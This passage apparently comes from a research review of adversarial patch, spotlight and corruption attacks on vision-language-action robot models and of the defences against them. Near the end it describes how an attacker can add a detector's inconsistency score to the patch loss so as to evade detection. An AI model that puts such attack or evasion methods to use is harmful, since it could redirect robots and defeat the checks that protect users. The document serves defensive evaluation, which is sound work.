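Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, fine-tuned three VLA models in two stages. The first stage used increasingly corrupted instructions and images, and the second, shorter stage used clean data to recover precision. The image corruptions included noise, colour jitter, blocked regions, shifts, rotation and cropping. The table gives the percentage-point change in success rate on simulated tasks.

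| Images in the test | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −1.0 | −0.8 | +2.8 |
| Noise or colour jitter | +1.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Part of the image hidden or replaced | +5.3 | +2.0 | +3.6 |
| Shift, rotation or crop | +6.7 | +5.3 | +18.8 |
| Noise that varies between frames, not used in training | +0.1 | −0.6 | +1.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve, since it already completed at least 88% of tasks in every row. For OpenVLA, the headline gain of 12.6 points on corruptions used in training matches the average of a 21-point gain on corrupted instructions and a 4.2-point gain on corrupted images, so most of it comes from the instructions rather than the camera images. The two-stage design made almost no difference on corrupted images. Mixing clean and corrupted data in a single stage gave 51.1% success on the image corruptions used in training, compared with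 51.3% for the full method.

The strength of the training corruptions matters as much as their type. A separate comparison used much stronger random noise, with a standard deviation of 27% of the full brightness range. OpenVLA succeeded 0.8% of the time before the training and 1.0% after it, while another method, trained with stronger noise, reached 60.9%. Success within the range of corruptions used in training does not guarantee success outside it, and the same is true of the range of transformations an attacker uses. Noise this strong makes OpenVLA fail almost every task even without a patch, so tests of noise as a defence need a control without one.

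Xie and colleagues tested two tasks on a real robot arm under colour jitter, rotation and changing noise, with ten trials for each combination of task and disturbance. With the defence, successes rose from 29 to 42 out of 60. On clean images, they fell from 18 to 16 out of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, reduce the model's sensitivity to its input directly. (The method that reached 60.9% is also called RobustVLA but is unrelated.) They let a pretrained model practise tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, and add a penalty:

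$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Jac}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[\min\left(\left\|\nabla_s\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right\|_2^2,\ G_{\max}\right)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the observation, $a$ the action and $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ the probability the model gives that action. The gradient measures how quickly this probability changes when the observation changes slightly, and $G_{\max}$ caps the penalty. Another penalty discourages sudden changes in the model's average movements from one training update to the next.

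Across shifts, rotation, colour jitter, occlusion and erased regions, the method averaged 82.5% success in simulation, compared with 80.8% for similar reinforcement learning without the penalties. The gain was largest under rotation, where success rose from 79.0% to 82.6%.

The gradient penalty does not necessarily protect against adversarial patches, even though attackers use similar gradients, because a gradient describes only small changes and a patch is a large one. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one level out of 255 gives a total change of about 1.5, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, with values scaled from 0 to 1. A 50 by 50 pixel patch that changes each value by half the range gives about 43. The penalty also lowers the average sensitivity over training images, while an attacker looks for the image where the model is most sensitive.

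Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on how much an observation error of limited size can reduce performance. In principle, the bound covers adversarial errors too. It contains a factor $L^H$, where $L$ limits how much a small difference can grow in one step and $H$ is the number of steps. If differences can grow by 10% per step, this factor exceeds a billion after 220 steps. The bound therefore explains the choice of penalty but gives no useful guarantee for a long task.

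### Random corruption and optimised attacks

Neither set of main experiments included an optimised adversarial patch. Xie and colleagues tested a "noise patch", but it contained random values. With this patch, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 50.3% to 57.8% after training, but this is only weak evidence that training would help against a patch designed to make the model fail.

A linear score shows how much the effects of random and optimised changes can differ. Suppose $n$ pixel values all have weight $w$ and each can change by $\varepsilon$ in either direction. If the directions are random, most changes cancel and the score typically moves by about $w\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. An attacker who chooses every direction can move it by $w\varepsilon n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as much. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values, so the optimised change is about 87 times as large. VLA models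 are not linear, so the ratio will differ, but an optimiser still searches for exceptional patterns that a random test would practically never contain.

Training on random corruptions can still be worthwhile because real cameras shift, blur and lose parts of the scene, but its results cannot replace a test under attack.

### When a model stops using colour

Training for robustness can also remove information that the robot needs. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, demonstrate this with coloured light. They searched for spotlight settings that disrupt SmolVLA, a small VLA model, using only the robot's behaviour and no gradients. In three simulated task suites, the settings they found reduced success rates from 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% to zero. Random spotlights reduced them to 15.4%, 7.8% and 22.4%.

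They then trained the model on images with randomly changed hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Under the optimised spotlight, this version succeeded in 78.8%, 93.2% and 47.2% of attempts, close to its results in normal light. By the usual measures, the defence had worked with almost no loss of performance.

A test with greyscale images showed that the defended model had learned to do without colour, which is a drawback of the defence. The original model's success rate fell to between 0 and 10%, while the defended model did as well as it had in colour, with 80.1%, 90.5% and 47.8%. The drawback was not apparent in the simulated tasks because they rarely require a robot to choose between objects that differ only in colour.

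Watanabe and colleagues used a real arm to compare a task with one red ball to a task where the robot had to pick up the red or the blue ball as instructed. They also tested a version trained with the same image changes except those to hue. SmolVLA's success rates come from 40 trials per condition with one ball and 80 with two.

| Training images | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two balls, normal light | Two balls, spotlight |
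|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.5% | 0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| All properties varied | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Hue kept fixed | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |

With all properties varied, the robot took the right ball in 39 of the 80 two-ball trials in normal light and the wrong ball in 37, about what guessing would give. The other four trials also failed.

This happened because the training software shifted hue by up to 180 degrees either way, which covers the whole colour circle. A red ball could therefore appear in any hue while the instruction still contained the word "red", so the ball's own hue gave no information about which action was correct. In principle the model could have compared the ball's hue with those of other objects, since the software shifted every hue in the picture together, but it evidently did not learn to. Training a model to ignore a property is safe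 only if the task never depends on that property. Mirroring training images would cause the same problem for a robot told to pick up the bowl on the left.

Keeping hue fixed preserved colour recognition, and varying the other properties widely seems to have provided most of the protection against the light. When the researchers also kept brightness fixed, success under the spotlight fell from 88.8% to 60.0%, and with narrower ranges of brightness and saturation it fell to 45.0%. The method also did best at telling red from pink, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness, even though the training varied both. Its success rate on this task was 82.5% in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, where every failure involved the wrong object.

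The fix helped less on π0.5, which succeeded in only 47.5% of two-ball trials before any augmentation and 51.3% after training with fixed hue. Most of its failures involved the wrong ball from the start. A defence cannot preserve an ability that the model never had, and a colour test on such a model would also miss the damage.

### Comparing the instruction with the model's reasoning

TRAP's patches redirect a robot by changing the reasoning it produces before it moves. Huang and colleagues therefore propose checking whether that reasoning still matches the user's instruction. For GraspVLA, a separate object detector finds the object named in the instruction, and software compares the object's position with the box the model draws. For MolmoAct, which plans a path through the image, the software compares the path with the detected object. For InstructVLA, which writes out subtasks, the software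 measures how similar the subtasks are in meaning to the instruction.

| Reasoning checked | Attacks rejected | False alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the object (GraspVLA) | 92.5% | 13.0% | 202 ms |
| Planned path (MolmoAct) | 87.4% | 23.0% | 114 ms |
| Written subtask (InstructVLA) | 91.9% | 13.9% | 2.6 ms |

The delays are modest, particularly for InstructVLA, which already takes about 1.3 seconds to produce an output. The general-purpose model GPT-5 was slower at the same checks and not consistently better. It rejected every attack on written subtasks with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, but its false-alarm rate on boxes was 25%.

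False alarms at these rates would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If one run in 1,000 involved an attack, and a check caught 92.5% of attacks but raised false alarms in 13% of normal runs, about one in 140 of its alarms would signal a real attack. Huang and colleagues do not state whether the rates apply to single checks or whole runs. If they apply to single checks and errors are independent, a normal task with ten checks has a 75% chance of at least one false alarm.

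The check also doesn't work for a model that produces no explicit reasoning, or against a patch that changes the movement but leaves the reasoning intact. The object detector uses the same camera image as the robot, so an attacker could design a patch to mislead both.

### Comparing vision with the robot's sensed position

The defence in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* relies on joint-sensor readings of the arm's pose (proprioception), which no patch can alter. Software combines these readings with the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration to calculate where the arm should appear in the image. It then compares this with the position inferred from the model's internal features.

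A vision network divides the image into small squares and computes a list of features for each. From clean images, the researchers learn the typical features of squares that contain the robot and of squares that contain background. During use, each square $k$ receives a weight $q_k$ for how closely it resembles the robot, and the weights sum to 1. The inconsistency score is

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k q_k\,\min_{j\in\text{robot}}\left\|\mathbf{p}_k-\mathbf{p}_j\right\|^2}$$

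where $\mathbf{p}_k$ is the centre of square $k$ and the minimum gives its distance to the nearest square where the arm should be. If 80% of the weight lies on the arm and 20% on a patch 100 pixels away, $D$ is about 45 pixels. This suits many patches designed to work across tasks, because they either create robot-like features at the patch or suppress those of the real arm.

When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the software finds the squares outside the arm that contribute most to it and stops the vision network from using them, a few at a time, until $D$ falls. In simulation, a patch made by VLA-Hijack, the attack that imitates a robot arm, cut π0's average success from 92% to 21%, and the defence raised it to 89%. On OpenVLA, all eight attacks left success at 10% or less in every suite, and the defence raised it to 40–75%. On unattacked tasks, the defence changed success by at most 3 points in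 any suite, so any false alarms did little harm.

The researchers also compared the proprioceptive check with feature squeezing, which applies image transformations and raises an alarm if the model's output changes. They measured both by AUROC, the chance that an attacked image scores higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against patches on OpenVLA, feature squeezing averaged 0.90 to 0.93 and the proprioceptive check at least 0.99. Against a picture of an extra robot arm, feature squeezing scored 0.53 and the proprioceptive check 0.97. An ordinary-looking arm still looks like an arm after the transformations, so the output hardly changes and feature squeezing has nothing to detect. Without retraining, the proprioceptive check still scored at least 0.90 in every test with altered lighting and backgrounds.

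A real robot arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with the attack and 16 of 20 with both the attack and the defence. The defence detected all 20 attacks. This is strong evidence that the defence works against that attack, the only one tried on hardware.

The method's developers acknowledge that it does not cover attacks that mislead the model about objects but leave its perception of the arm intact. A TRAP patch that moves GraspVLA's box from a carrot to a knife might be such an attack. Checking the reasoning against the instruction could catch it, so the two checks may complement each other, but neither study tests them together.

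### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test uses an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. If the defence transforms images, the attacker includes those transformations in the EOT average. If it raises an alarm when a score is high, the attacker adds the score to the loss:

$$\min_p\ L_{\mathrm{attack}}(p)+\lambda D(p)$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on avoiding detection. Testing a defence only on patches made before it existed shows how well it works against attackers who don't know about it.

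Of these six studies, only *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* reports such a test. The attacker tried to keep the features of the real arm unchanged in one version and included the inconsistency score in another. With a small $\lambda$, the patches disrupted the robot but remained detectable, while with a large $\lambda$ they were harder to detect but had little more effect than random noise.

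This result is encouraging, but the researchers adapted one existing attack and tested it on OpenVLA in one simulated suite. A different optimiser or objective might do better. Sitawarin and colleagues' randomised classifier held up fairly well against a basic EOT attack but failed almost completely against a better optimised one, so an adaptive attack may fail because the attack itself is weak.

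*Hidden in Plain Sight* tested defences against optimised patches, as did Huang and colleagues, but neither reports testing patches optimised against the defence. Watanabe and colleagues do not state whether they searched again for the most harmful light after training each defended model, so those models may have faced a spotlight chosen to disrupt the original model.

### What an evaluation should report

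A sound evaluation reports task success with no patch, with an unoptimised patch of the same size and with the optimised patch, each with and without the defence. For a targeted attack, it also reports both the overall failure rate and how often the robot completes the attacker's task.

The tests need to include tasks that depend on information the defence might discard, such as choosing between objects of the same shape but different colours for colour augmentation, or reading labels for software that covers text. For a detector, it is useful to report false alarms per completed task at the threshold in use, the delay, and what the robot does after an alarm, with safe stops counted separately from completed tasks.

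Researchers should show that an adaptive attack was a serious attempt to break the defence. They can show that it works with the defence switched off, report results for several objectives and values of $\lambda$, and check that more optimisation steps or more sampled views no longer improve it. For a random defence, they should also report the number of samples per step, because too few can make the gradient so noisy that the defence looks stronger than it is.

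Reports of physical tests should state the distances, angles and lighting covered, and give results for each range as well as the average. The tests should use several independently optimised prints, with the number of trials reported for each, since a defence may stop one print only because that print is unusually weak.
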